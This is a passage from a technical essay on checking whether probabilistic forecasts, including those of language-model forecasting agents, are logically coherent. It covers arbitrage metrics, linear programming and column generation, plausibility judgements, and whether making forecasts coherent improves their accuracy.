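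The judge rejected almost 9% of the sets of alternatives, which are harder to write because they must cover every possibility without overlapping. The researchers then read 50 approved groups of each type and found no mistakes, but 50 is a small sample. If 5.8% of the approved groups were wrong, a sample of 50 would still contain no mistakes one time in twenty, so about 21 of the 369 approved sets of alternatives could be faulty.

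The third case applies to a log, where different people wrote the questions and nobody recorded how they are related. Kotawala leaves this problem open but mentions a partial solution, which is to use classifiers that judge pairs of questions. A thousand questions form 499,500 pairs, so a classifier that wrongly finds a relation in one of every thousand unrelated pairs would add about 500 false relations.

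Checking pairs of questions is also not enough. In the example about the rate cut (A), the finance minister (B) and the early election (C), the only relation between two questions is that "A or B" and "not A, or C" can't both be false, and the answers of 0.80 and 0.70 satisfy it. The contradiction comes from a relation among all three questions, because the first two statements together imply "B or C". A classifier that checks only pairs would miss this relation, and the program would report that the answers are coherent.

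It would be better to translate each question into a logical formula about shared events, as the labels "A or B" and "not A, or C" do. The computer can then work out every relation, however many questions it involves. The difficult part is judging whether two questions that mention a rate cut refer to the same event.

### Deadlines and resolution criteria

"By June" could mean before June begins or before it ends. Suppose the first question's rules count a rate cut until June 30, but the second question's rules count one only until May 31. If the bank makes its first cut in June, the answer to both questions is "yes" even if the minister stays and there is no early election, so the first two statements no longer imply "B or C".

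This adds one possible world, which makes the three answers coherent. The stated probabilities exceeded the old limit by 0.15, so the forecaster only has to give the new world a probability of at least 0.15. If the deadlines were reversed, the contradiction would remain, because any cut early enough to count for the first question would also count for the second.

Real questions have similar problems. Paleka and colleagues took one example from Metaculus titled "Will SpaceX land people on Mars before 2030?" The rules in their processed version allow a landing until December 31, 2030, and also require a crew member to go outside. Suppose another site asks whether SpaceX will land a person on Mars by the end of 2029, which paraphrases the title but not the rules. A landing in 2030 could satisfy only the first question, and a landing in 2029 after which nobody left the spacecraft would satisfy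 only the second. All four combinations of answers are possible, so any pair of probabilities for the two questions is coherent.

Small differences in wording also matter. If a share price closes above $150 at least once by May 31, it has also done so by June 30. But a close above $150 *on* May 31 doesn't determine whether the price closes above $150 on June 30.

When the parts of a combined question have different deadlines, its rules must state each one. Paleka and colleagues give the combined question the latest of these deadlines, but the forecaster receives only the title and the rules. Without the separate deadlines, an event could happen after its own question's deadline but before the combined question's, so "both happen" could come true even though the answer to one of the original questions was "no".

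### How errors in the relations affect the result

If we omit a true relation, the list contains worlds that can't occur. The trader's bets then have to succeed in those worlds too, so the arbitrage profit can only fall or stay the same, and we may miss real incoherence. Adding a false relation can make coherent forecasts look incoherent, because it removes worlds in which the trader would have lost. Extra worlds can also make the bounds from natural extension too wide, and missing worlds can make them too narrow.

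When some relations are doubtful, it makes sense to run the program twice, first with only the relations we are sure of and then with the doubtful ones added. If the trader can profit in the first run, the answers are incoherent. If the trader can't profit in either run, the doubtful relations don't affect the verdict. If the trader can profit only in the second run, the verdict depends on the doubtful relations, and somebody needs to check them.

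A relation that is almost always true does little harm. Suppose a coherent forecaster gives a total probability of δ to the worlds that a false relation excludes. If we remove those worlds and scale up the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, no answer changes by more than δ, so the invented arbitrage profit is at most δ. In the example with two deadlines, δ is 0.15 and the invented profit is 0.05. An exception with a probability of 1%, such as a cancelled election, can add at most 0.01. But that is nearly five times the average profit that Andrews and Sarkar measured for GPT-OSS-120B, so testing very coherent forecasters requires relations with even rarer exceptions.

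Once the questions resolve, their outcomes can show that an assumed relation between them was false. Kotawala replaced incoherent answers with the nearest coherent ones and compared the Brier scores. Scores improved for negation, "and" and partition groups, but got slightly worse for "or" groups, by 0.0027 on average. Kotawala calls the "or" result borderline (*p* = 0.07) and attributes it to a few outcomes that didn't fit the relation.

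The *p*-value understates the evidence for such outcomes. By the theorem of Predd and colleagues, moving to the nearest coherent answers can't worsen a group's score if all its outcomes fit the relation. So if Kotawala scored every question in each group, the increase can't be due to bad luck, and some groups must have had impossible outcomes, such as "no" for both events and "yes" for "either of them".

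Kotawala attributes the noisy resolutions to Polymarket, but the "or" groups came from Paleka and colleagues' benchmark. Either someone recorded the wrong outcome, or the combined question had different rules from its parts. Only mismatched rules would also affect a coherence test.

### Why the general problem is hard

A set of *n* questions can have up to $2^n$ combinations of answers. The relations between the questions may rule out nearly all of them. In the stock experiment, for example, 14 questions had only four possible worlds. But a hundred loosely related questions could have about $10^{30}$ possible worlds.

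*Probabilistic Satisfiability* (Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou, 1988) studies the problem of deciding whether stated probabilities for a set of logical statements are coherent. Ordinary satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether a set of statements can all be true together. It is the special case in which every stated probability is 1, so probabilistic satisfiability is at least as hard.

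Both problems are *NP-complete*. Anyone can check a proposed solution quickly, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case. According to *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (Finger, 2019), probabilistic satisfiability is NP-complete even for some types of statements that make ordinary satisfiability easy. Statements with two parts joined by "or", like those in the example, are one such type.

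**If a model's probabilities for *n* questions are coherent, some distribution over at most *n* + 1 worlds reproduces them**, so a proposed solution never has to be long and is quick to check. Each world has a column containing its answers to the *n* questions, plus a 1 for the rule that the weights sum to 1. More than *n* + 1 such columns are always linearly dependent, so if a distribution uses more worlds than that, we can raise some weights and lower others without changing their sum or any question's probability. We continue until one weight reaches zero, drop that world, and repeat until at most *n* + 1 are left. For a hundred questions, 101 worlds are enough to prove coherence, if we can find the right ones.

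### Adding worlds one at a time

*Column generation* is a method for finding those worlds without listing all the others. Its name refers to the columns of the matrix of questions and worlds. For the arbitrage profit, it works like this:

1. Start with a short list of possible worlds.
2. Solve the linear program as if no other worlds existed. This gives the trader's best bets and a provisional profit.
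3. Search all the possible worlds for the one in which these bets do worst.
4. If the trader earns at least the provisional profit even there, stop, because that profit is correct. Otherwise, add the world to the list and return to step 2.

These are the rounds for the answers 0.80, 0.70 and 0.35, starting with the world in which none of the three events happens:

| Round | World added | Best bets | Provisional profit | Worst result in any world |
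|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing happens | sell "A or B" | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| 2 | only the rate cut | sell "B or C" | 0.35 | −0.65 |
| 3 | all three events | sell a third each of "A or B" and "not A, or C"; buy a third of "B or C" | 0.05 | 0.05 |

In the first round, selling "A or B" looks like a certain gain of 80 cents because the list contains no world in which the statement is true. The search finds one, and the bet fails. By the third round the bets win everywhere, so the method stops after using three of the eight worlds. (Several worlds can tie for the worst result, and a different choice could have taken more rounds.)

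The provisional profit is at least as large as the true profit, because leaving worlds off the list has the same effect as assuming a false relation. The true profit is at least as large as the worst result, or at least zero if that result is negative. Someone who only wants to know whether the profit exceeds 0.01 can therefore often stop early.

Step 3 contains the difficult part. Let $x_i$ be 1 if the answer to question *i* is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". The stakes $b_i$ and the stated probabilities are fixed at this point, so the search has to find

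$$\min_{x}\ \sum_i b_i\,x_i \quad \text{over all combinations of answers } x \text{ that logic allows.}$$

This search is an *integer program*, a linear program whose unknowns must be whole numbers. The relations become inequalities. For example, $x_1 \le x_2$ means that the first event implies the second. The search is also a *maximum satisfiability* problem, in which a solver must satisfy the relations and tries to maximize the total weight of the other conditions it satisfies. Here those conditions are a "no" to every question the trader bought and a "yes" to every question the trader sold.

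Finger describes a version that only decides whether the answers are coherent. It starts with worlds that reproduce the stated probabilities exactly, even if some of those worlds are impossible. To build them, it sorts the answers from highest to lowest and treats each event as if it implied all the more likely ones. For answers of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.35, the starting weights are 0.20 on "no" to all three questions, 0.10 on "yes" to the first only, 0.35 on "yes" to the first two only, and 0.35 on "yes" to all three. The first and third combinations are impossible, and together they hold 0.55 of the weight.

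The algorithm then adds possible worlds to reduce that misplaced weight. In each round, a satisfiability solver looks for a world that could reduce it further, though not necessarily the best one. The answers are coherent if the misplaced weight reaches zero, and incoherent if the solver first proves that no remaining world can reduce it. In the example, the weight never falls below 0.15, the amount by which the answers exceed their limit.

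### How large a problem computers can solve

Column generation always finishes, but Finger notes that the number of rounds has no polynomial limit. In principle it could grow like $2^n$, and each round also requires a search that can be hard.

Typical problems are often much easier than the worst case. *Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022) describes how solving time varies across randomly generated instances of probabilistic satisfiability. Solvers are fast when there are few constraints, because a solution is easy to find, and when there are many, because a contradiction is easy to find. They slow down sharply in between, near the point where about half the instances are coherent. A log of loosely connected forecasts is probably in the easy range with few constraints, but forecasting questions aren't random formulas, and nobody seems to have measured this for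 them.

The choice of algorithm matters less if a computer can list all the worlds. Nakharutai and colleagues tested three standard methods for linear programs on problems with up to 256 bets and 256 worlds, averaging the times across 1,000 random sets of each size. The methods took about the same time on small problems, but on large ones an improved version of the *primal-dual method*, which works on a linear program and its dual together, was at least three times as fast as the others. For incoherent sets, they chose the hardest kind, in which a single bet causes the sure loss. Their largest problems were about the size of Andrews and Sarkar's four-day test.

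One of their improvements applies when we only want to know whether a sure loss exists. The program can then drop the cap on the stakes and stop as soon as it finds any combination of bets that wins in every world. This saves time on incoherent sets but doesn't measure how incoherent they are.

### Splitting the questions into clusters

Most questions in a large log have no logical connection to each other. We can link questions that share an underlying event or have some other known relation, then treat each connected cluster separately. A hundred questions in 20 clusters of five need at most 640 columns, 32 for each cluster, instead of up to about $10^{30}$.

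Checking the clusters separately gives the same result as checking the whole set if every world of one cluster is compatible with every world of the others. If each cluster has a distribution that matches its answers, we can combine these distributions as if the clusters were independent, and the combined distribution matches all the answers. The whole set is therefore coherent exactly when each cluster is, and its arbitrage profit is the largest profit in any cluster.

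Two clusters can be checked separately even if their events are statistically dependent. An election may well affect interest rates, but as long as every election result could occur with every interest rate, the election probabilities can't contradict the interest rate probabilities. A single question that combines events from two clusters joins them, so a few such questions can turn many small problems into one large one.

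Splitting the questions into clusters also helps the leave-one-out test when a log contains two unrelated conflicts. If the conflicts are in separate clusters, neither prevents the program from computing bounds for questions outside its own cluster.

### Checking the relations that matter

Even within a cluster, nobody has to verify every relation in advance. The winning bets usually involve only a few questions, and a reviewer can look for outcomes in which the trader would lose. In the example with A, B and C, the trader would lose under only one of the eight conceivable combinations of answers: "yes" to "A or B", "yes" to "not A, or C" and "no" to "B or C". The reviewer can read the rules of those three questions and consider whether that combination could happen.

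If the reviewer notices that the two deadlines for the rate cut differ, they have found a possible world that the list left out. We add that world and solve the program again, as in column generation, except that the reviewer finds the missing world instead of a solver. If no such world exists, the contradiction is real. This process removes only false contradictions. It can miss real ones, because if the list omits a true relation, the program may find no winning bets for the reviewer to check.

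## Forecasts that are coherent but implausible

Even with a correct list of possible worlds, the linear program accepts many forecasts that hardly anyone would believe. FutureSearch gives the example of an agent that forecasts an 8% chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine and a 7% chance that it invades Austria. The two forecasts are coherent, because Austria is one of those countries and 7% is less than 8%. But together they imply an 87.5% chance that Russia invades Austria if it invades any European country other than Ukraine.

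Natural extension doesn't rule out the 7% for Austria, because a probability of 8% for the whole group only limits Austria's probability to between 0 and 8%. Logic often leaves bounds this wide. Rejecting the 7% takes some knowledge of the world, such as where Austria is.

### Adding a judgement to the linear program

Suppose somebody judges that Austria's share of the risk is at most 20%. If "Europe" stands for the invasion of any European country other than Ukraine, the judgement is

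$$P(\text{Austria}) \le 0.2\,P(\text{Europe}).$$

Both sides of the inequality are sums of weights on possible worlds, so the program can include it as another constraint. Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, uses the same form for any judgement that one event is at least *c* times as probable as another. Here, "Europe" must be at least five times as probable as "Austria".

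If the 8% stays fixed, the probability for Austria may not exceed 0.016. If both forecasts can move, the smallest uniform change ε that satisfies the constraint solves

$$0.07 - \varepsilon = 0.2\,(0.08 + \varepsilon),$$

which gives ε = 0.045 and corrected forecasts of 12.5% and 2.5%. This is an odd repair, since it raises the forecast for Europe by more than half. FutureSearch suggests raising that forecast a little and lowering the one for Austria a lot. Minimizing the sum of the squared changes does this, and gives 9.0% and 1.8%.

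The 0.045 is not a guaranteed profit. To bet on the judgement, a trader would sell 5/6 of a contract on Austria and buy 1/6 of a contract on Europe, which leaves 4.5 cents in hand. The trader keeps that money if Russia invades nobody, but loses 62 cents if Russia invades Austria. Anyone who accepts the 20% limit expects the trader to gain at least 4.5 cents on average. By the forecaster's own numbers, the trader only breaks even. **A violation therefore shows that the forecaster disagrees with whoever set the 20%. It is not a Dutch book.**

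The size of the disagreement depends on the limit:

| Limit on Austria's share | Highest probability for Austria if Europe stays at 8% | Smallest uniform change |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4% | 6.3 points |
| 20% | 1.6% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 4% | 2 points |
| 87.5% | 7% | none |

Nobody has to defend exactly 20% to object to the forecasts, because any limit below 87.5% gives a violation.

If the forecaster is still available, we can ask it how likely an invasion of Austria would be if Russia invaded another European country. If it answers 20%, its three answers are incoherent, and a trader can guarantee a profit of 0.025 per unit staked. This test relies only on the forecaster's own answers, whereas if we have only a log of its past forecasts, somebody else has to estimate that conditional probability.

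Judgements don't need to contain numbers. In an example from Walley's *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems* (1996), someone thinks that a football team probably won't win, that a win is more likely than a draw, and that a draw is more likely than a loss. Together, these judgements imply that the probability of a win is between 1/3 and 1/2, the probability of a draw is between 1/4 and 1/2, and the probability of a loss is at most 1/3.

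### Independence and maximum entropy

Using a general assumption that narrows all the bounds at once is faster than setting limits one at a time. Suppose A is the rate cut, B is the finance minister's departure and C is the early election. The table shows the effect of adding two such assumptions to the answers of 0.80 for "A or B" and 0.70 for "not A, or C".

| Question | Logic alone | A, B and C independent | Maximum entropy |
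|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 to 0.80 | 0.30 to 0.80 | 0.55 |
| B | 0 to 0.80 | 0 to 0.71 | 0.525 |
| C | 0 to 0.70 | 0 to 0.625 | 0.475 |
| B or C | 0.50 to 1 | 0.625 to 0.76 | 0.75 |

*Independence* means that learning about some of the events would not change the probabilities of the others, so we can multiply their probabilities. If *a* is the probability of a rate cut, the two answers become

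$$(1-a)\,(1-P(B)) = 0.20, \qquad a\,(1-P(C)) = 0.30.$$

Multiplying the two equations and dividing by $a(1-a)$ gives the probability that neither B nor C happens, so

$$P(B \text{ or } C) = 1 - \frac{0.06}{a(1-a)}.$$

This is 0.625 when *a* is 0.80, rises to 0.76 when *a* is 0.50, and stays between those values for every other permitted *a*.

The independence assumption can make a sensible forecaster look wrong. Suppose a forecaster is certain that the minister would lose the job if there were an early election. It gives the election a 40% chance, the minister's departure 60% and an unrelated rate cut 50%. Its answers to the first two questions are then 0.80 and 0.70, and its answer to "B or C" is 0.60, because the minister departs whenever there is an early election. These answers are coherent, but a test that assumes independence would reject the 0.60 because it is below 0.625.

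Requiring independence also makes the calculation harder, because it involves multiplying two unknown probabilities, which a linear program can't do. As *Inference in Polytrees with Sets of Probabilities* (2012) notes, the set of distributions that satisfy independence is not convex. For example, two events are independent if both are certain to happen, and also if both are certain not to. In an even mixture of those two distributions, either both events happen or neither does, so they are not independent. The problem disappears if the forecaster has stated the probability of one of the two independent events, since that factor is then a fixed number.

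*Maximum entropy* selects the single distribution in the credal set with the largest value of $-\sum_j w_j \log w_j$. This spreads the weight as evenly as the stated answers allow. In the example, it divides 0.20 equally between two worlds, 0.30 between two others and 0.50 among the remaining four. Every question then has an exact answer, but requiring forecasts to match those answers would be far too strict a test. A forecaster with good evidence for a rate cut could give the cut a 75% probability without contradicting either of its other answers.

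The result also depends on how we describe the worlds. In *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, Halpern and Koller show that if we know nothing about an object, maximum entropy gives a probability of 1/2 that it is colorful. If we instead treat red, blue and green as separate properties, and call an object colorful if it has at least one of them, the probability is 7/8. Austria's probability changes in the same way. If the list of worlds distinguishes only between Austria and other countries, maximum entropy gives Austria half of the 8%, or 4%. If the list includes 40 countries separately and assumes that Russia would invade at most one, Austria gets 0.2%.

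Halpern and Koller prove that this defect isn't specific to maximum entropy. If a method ignores irrelevant information and its conclusions don't depend on the description, it can conclude essentially nothing beyond what holds in every distribution that fits the information, which is what natural extension gives. Even a weak default assumption of independence depends on the description. Walley also objects that maximum entropy hides how little we know. In the football example, it gives each result 1/3, just as it would without the three judgements.

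### Using a model to judge plausibility

FutureSearch uses a language model to judge plausibility. The company's 2026 study used BTF-3, its own benchmark of questions that have already resolved. Nine research agents answered the same 1,430 yes/no questions, forecasting from a simulated date in the past with a frozen copy of the web.

A reviewing model then went through each agent's forecasts in date order. It looked for questions that depended on the same developments, settled on one view of those developments, and revised forecasts that didn't fit it. It could use only questions the agent could already have seen. The consistency score is the total size of these revisions, in percentage points, divided by the number of questions. For example, moving one forecast from 8% to 9% and another from 7% to 2% would give 3 points per question.

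The agent built on Claude Opus 5 scored best, at 0.96 points per question, and was also the most accurate. The one built on Claude Sonnet 5 scored worst, at 2.04, and was the least accurate. The reviewer didn't change most forecasts because their questions had no related ones, so the forecasts it did revise moved by more than these averages.

Across the nine agents, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85, where 1 would mean identical rankings. FutureSearch also repeatedly resampled the questions to check which differences in the agents' scores persisted. The consistency score distinguished 26 of the 36 pairs of agents, and the Brier score distinguished 22.

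The reviewer's changes also made the forecasts more accurate. Brier scores improved for all nine agents, by 0.0003 to 0.0031, although only four of the improvements were statistically significant. The agents whose forecasts changed most tended to improve most.

### What the score measures

A single mistaken assumption can make a set of forecasts consistent but wrong. FutureSearch argues that individually reasonable forecasts are unlikely to be both, because their errors would all have to point in the same direction. But an agent that wrongly expects a ceasefire to hold will make errors on troop movements, sanctions and energy prices that fit together. If the reviewing model makes the same assumption, it will not correct any of them.

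A more serious problem is that the reviewer has its own opinions about the questions. To lower the forecast for Austria, it needs to know something about Austria. The score may therefore partly measure how closely an agent agrees with a good forecaster, and that alone could produce a correlation with accuracy. If an event has a true probability of *q*, the expected Brier score of a forecast *p* is

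$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The last term is the same for every agent, so only the distance from *q* affects the ranking. If the reviewer's own estimate is close to *q*, an agent's distance from that estimate will predict its accuracy, whether or not its forecasts are coherent.

Some scoring methods, called *proxy scoring rules*, replace the unknown outcome with an estimate built from many people's forecasts. According to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), this combined estimate is usually better than any one person's. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) explains that the resulting scores reflect accuracy as long as the estimate is unbiased. These scores are a reasonable way to rank forecasters before questions resolve, but they don't measure consistency.

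The improvement in Brier scores may not come from comparing related questions, because a reviewer can improve forecasts without doing so. Yuan and colleagues trained a reviewing model that improved a forecaster's Brier score by 9.3% when it saw related questions. A version that saw only repeated forecasts of the same question, with the reasoning behind them, improved it by 8.9%, and the difference was not significant. Their reviewer learned from past outcomes, so FutureSearch's may behave differently. A direct test would be to have the reviewer revise each forecast without seeing any others and check how much of the correlation remains.

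Measuring changes in percentage points also favors agents that give low probabilities. If another agent gave 0.8% for Europe and 0.7% for Austria, the implied share for Austria would still be 87.5%, but the correction would be a tenth as large. If most questions resolve "no", low probabilities would improve an agent's Brier score too, which would strengthen the correlation.

The sample has only nine agents, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each appear more than once, with different settings or software. The correlation also depends heavily on Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, which are first and last in both rankings. Without them, it would fall from 0.85 to about 0.68, and seven agents are too few to rule out chance at that level.

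The result for Opus 5 is also less certain than the others because its training data extends closest to the questions' dates. FutureSearch (2026) found no sign that the data included any outcomes, but acknowledges that more recent data could have helped the model research the questions. This could have made its forecasts more accurate and closer to the reviewer's views.

Separating 26 pairs of agents instead of 22 shows that the consistency score is less noisy, but not that it ranks the additional pairs correctly. The average length of the agents' answers might separate all 36 pairs and still be unrelated to their accuracy.

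FutureSearch builds and sells forecasting systems, and it also created the benchmark, ran the agents and designed the score. The reviewing step is on by default in the forecaster it sells, according to its *World Modeling*. The company lets readers inspect every revision for five of the nine agents. In its *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026), it also warns that a team can overfit a benchmark it keeps using during development. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* tracks the benchmark's accuracy results but takes them from FutureSearch's own page, so it isn't an independent check.

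A linear program could make the reviewer's judgements easier to examine. The reviewer would write down limits, such as the 20% for Austria, before seeing any agent's forecasts. The program would then compute the smallest correction for each agent under the same limits. The limits would still reflect the reviewer's knowledge, but anyone who disagreed with one could change it and recompute the scores.

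FutureSearch hopes to use consistency to decide which agents to trust on questions decades ahead. But the questions in its study resolved within weeks or months, and a reviewer's sense of what is plausible may be much less reliable over decades. FutureSearch has since added agents built on GPT-6 Astra, Muse Spark 1.3 and GLM-5.3 to the benchmark. Measuring these agents' consistency would be a more immediate test of whether the correlation holds for models outside the original nine.

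## What coherence says about accuracy, and how incoherent forecasts are repaired

FutureSearch found that its more consistent agents were also more accurate, but the model that judged their consistency used its knowledge of the world as well as logic. In comparisons of many forecasters, those that score better on purely logical measures of coherence also tend to be more accurate. It is much less clear that making one forecaster more coherent makes it more accurate.

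### How coherence and accuracy vary together

Paleka and colleagues scored forecasters built on eight models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, on questions that resolved after every model's training cutoff. For each check, they calculated the correlation between a forecaster's average violation and its Brier score. Lower is better on both, so a positive correlation means that the more coherent forecasters were also more accurate. These are the results for the logarithmic arbitrage metric:

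| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| And-or | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

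The 0.92 for the conditional check is the highest of 40 correlations (ten checks, two metrics and two sets of questions), so the true figure is probably somewhat lower. The −0.36 for negation could easily be due to chance. There were at most 16 forecasters, and even with 16, two unrelated scores would give a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in six.

The conditional checks may also be more informative than the negation check, because a forecaster that knows little may keep its answers close to 50%, which passes the negation check but fails the conditional ones. A low inconsistency score on negation pairs can therefore come from ignorance as well as from careful forecasting.

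Better models may be both more coherent and more accurate, so general capability could explain much of the correlation. To see how much, Paleka and colleagues compared the Brier scores with error rates on the college-level part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. The correlation was 0.55 on the questions from forecasting sites and 0.38 on those from news. The correlations for the combined arbitrage metric were only slightly higher, at 0.62 and 0.49, even though MMLU contains no forecasts. Those for the frequentist metric were clearly higher, at 0.85 and 0.66, but with so few forecasters these differences are uncertain too.

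Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 between arbitrage profit and Brier score across the 15 models in their stock-return study. The profits differed by a factor of about 100, while the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Only 32 of the 105 pairs of models had clearly different Brier scores. Five of the models are from Anthropic and five are from OpenAI, and models from one developer may share strengths and weaknesses, so the sample amounts to fewer than 15 independent observations.

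Part of this correlation may be specific to the task. The next day's return on an unnamed stock is very hard to predict, so a good strategy is to state how often returns usually fall in each range. If returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster that did this perfectly would score about 0.205 on average. A model loses accuracy mainly by departing from these usual frequencies, and haphazard departures also make its answers incoherent. On questions about politics or technology, where forecasters differ more in what they know, coherence may be a weaker sign of accuracy.

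Memorization could also have raised the correlation, since a model that had memorized a return in training would be both accurate and coherent about it. Memorizing one return in ten would lower a model's Brier score by about 0.02, roughly the difference between the best and worst models. However, the prompt didn't name the company, so a model would have had to identify the stock from its past returns.

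### Moving to the nearest coherent answers

Comparing models can't show what would happen if one of them became more coherent, but one kind of repair provably improves the score. Predd and colleagues show that for any incoherent set of answers, some coherent set scores better in every possible world. Under the Brier score, the nearest coherent set does this, where distance is the square root of the summed squared changes to the answers. Moving to the nearest coherent set is called *projection*.

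To prove the result for the Brier score, write $p$ for the list of stated probabilities, $m$ for the nearest coherent list, and $y$ for the outcomes in some possible world, coded 0 or 1. The list $y$ is itself coherent, because a probability distribution can put all its weight on that world. Any mixture of two coherent lists is also coherent, so every point on the straight line from $m$ to $y$ is coherent. If we move a small fraction $t$ of the way along this line, the squared distance from $p$ becomes

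$$\|p-m\|^2 - 2t\,(p-m)\cdot(y-m) + t^2\,\|y-m\|^2.$$

Here $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries, and the dot means that we multiply matching entries and add the results. If $(p-m)\cdot(y-m)$ were positive, a small enough $t$ would bring us closer to $p$ than $m$ is. But $m$ is the nearest coherent list, so this product must be zero or negative. The total squared error of the original answers is then

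$$\|p-y\|^2 = \|p-m\|^2 + \|m-y\|^2 - 2\,(p-m)\cdot(y-m)\ \ge\ \|p-m\|^2 + \|m-y\|^2.$$

**Projection therefore lowers the total squared error by at least the squared distance, whatever happens.**

In the example, the stated probabilities are 0.80 for the rate cut (A), 0.70 for the finance minister (B) and 0.35 for the early election (C). The nearest coherent probabilities are 0.75, 0.65 and 0.40, so the squared distance is 3 × 0.05², or 0.0075. The table covers the five logically possible combinations of answers.

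| "A or B" | "not A, or C" | "B or C" | Total error before | Total error after | Gain | Forecasts that get worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.5525 | 0.5450 | 0.0075 | first and second |
| yes | no | no | 0.6525 | 0.6450 | 0.0075 | first and third |
| no | yes | no | 0.8525 | 0.8450 | 0.0075 | second and third |
| yes | no | yes | 0.9525 | 0.8450 | 0.1075 | first |
| no | yes | yes | 1.1525 | 1.0450 | 0.1075 | second |

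If all three events happen, lowering the first two forecasts makes them less accurate, but the third improves by more than those two worsen combined. At least one forecast gets worse in every row of the table, which is possible because the theorem only guarantees that the total improves.

A coherent list $m$ cannot be improved in this way. Some distribution over the possible worlds reproduces $m$, and under that distribution the expected total error of any other list $g$ is higher than that of $m$ by exactly $\|g-m\|^2$. So $g$ must do worse than $m$ in at least one world.

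Predd and colleagues prove both results for every continuous *proper* scoring rule, meaning a rule under which forecasters expect their best score only if they state the probability they believe. Each rule has its own measure of distance, so the nearest coherent answers can differ slightly between rules. Average absolute error is not proper, because someone who believes an event is 60% likely expects an error of 0.48 from saying 60% and a lower error of 0.47 from saying 65%.

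The correction that comes with the arbitrage profit has no such guarantee, because it limits only the largest change and may move answers that don't conflict with any others. Suppose a forecaster gives an event 0.50, its negation 0.60 and an unrelated event 0.30. Repairing the pair requires changes of at least 0.05, so the linear program may also move the unrelated event to 0.35 without increasing the largest change. If the unrelated event doesn't happen, its squared error rises by 0.0325, while the repair lowers the pair's total squared error by only 0.005.

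A repair keeps the guarantee even if it uses only some of the known relations. Dragonevskiy points out that the proof works for any convex set that contains all the possible outcomes, including the larger sets that come from testing small groups. A false relation can remove the guarantee, and Kotawala shows that projection can then make the expected score worse.

The theorem also gives a minimum for how much projection improves the Brier score. Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent model in the stock-return study, had an average arbitrage profit of 0.199, so on an average stock-day at least one of its 14 answers had to move by about 20 percentage points to make them coherent. Projection would have lowered its Brier score by at least 0.199²/14, or 0.0028, which is about 15% of the difference between the best and worst models. For GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, the same calculation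 gives a minimum improvement of less than a millionth.

### Correcting one forecast at a time

Paleka and colleagues used the arbitrage metric to build a forecaster that corrects itself, which they call ArbitrageForecaster. It answers a question in four steps:

1. Write the related questions that one of the checks needs, such as the question's negation.
2. Get a forecast for each of them from the underlying model, GPT-4o-mini.
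3. Find the prices that give a trader the largest guaranteed profit. These prices are coherent.
4. Return the new price for the original question and discard the others.

The returned answers can still contradict one another, because the system corrects the answer to each question using a different set of related questions. In the researchers' example, a model gives a probability of 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. When asked the first question, the system compares it with the second and returns about 0.55. When asked the second, the system compares that with the third and returns about 0.65.

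The researchers repeated the correction up to four times to bring the answers closer together, starting each round from the previous round's corrected forecasts. When a check involves two questions, each round doubles the number of forecasts needed, so four rounds take 16. The corrections made GPT-4o-mini more consistent on the checks they used, and further rounds helped more. Consistency improved most on negation, then on paraphrase, and least on expected evidence. Correcting for negation and paraphrase together improved consistency on both. But the corrections did not reliably improve the system's consistency on other checks or the accuracy of its forecasts.

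The projection theorem helps to explain the lack of progress on accuracy. It guarantees a lower total error for the whole group, but the system keeps only one answer from the group, and that answer may be one of those that get worse. (The system uses the logarithmic version of the nearest point, but the same reasoning applies.)

Results from Yuan and colleagues show how the discarded questions can receive all of the benefit. Their forecaster, GPT-5.1 with web search, had a Brier score of 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on their negations. The squared difference between the sum of the two forecasts and 1 averaged 0.047. To repair such a pair by projection, we average the forecast for the event with 1 minus the forecast for its negation. The squared error of an average of two forecasts is their mean squared error minus a quarter of the squared difference between them, so the repaired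 Brier score would be

$$\frac{0.152 + 0.176}{2} - \frac{0.047}{4} = 0.152.$$

Averaging the two forecasts would improve the score on the negations from 0.176 to 0.152, but the score on the original questions would stay the same. This is because the forecasts for the negations were worse, which cancels the benefit of averaging in a second forecast.

Projection also doesn't correct errors that related answers share. If an event has a true probability of 40% and a forecaster gives it 70% and its negation 30%, both forecasts are off by 30 points. But they add up to 100%, so projection leaves them unchanged.

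Repair can also lower other measures of accuracy. Dragonevskiy used a linear program to repair the answers of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to questions about known facts. The share of answers on the correct side of 50% rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on negation pairs, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs that asked the same thing in two formats. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies to squared error and to repairs that choose the nearest coherent answers by squared distance.

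### Forecasters who answer only some questions

Projection works on an incomplete group of questions because it adds up changes only for the answers that exist. This makes it useful for combining several forecasters who chose different questions.

Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, give an example with three judges and two events, *E* and *F*:

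| Event | Alice | Bob | Chris | Simple average | Pooled and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.75 | 0.60 | no answer | 0.675 | 0.675 |
| F | 0.20 | no answer | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| E and F | no answer | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

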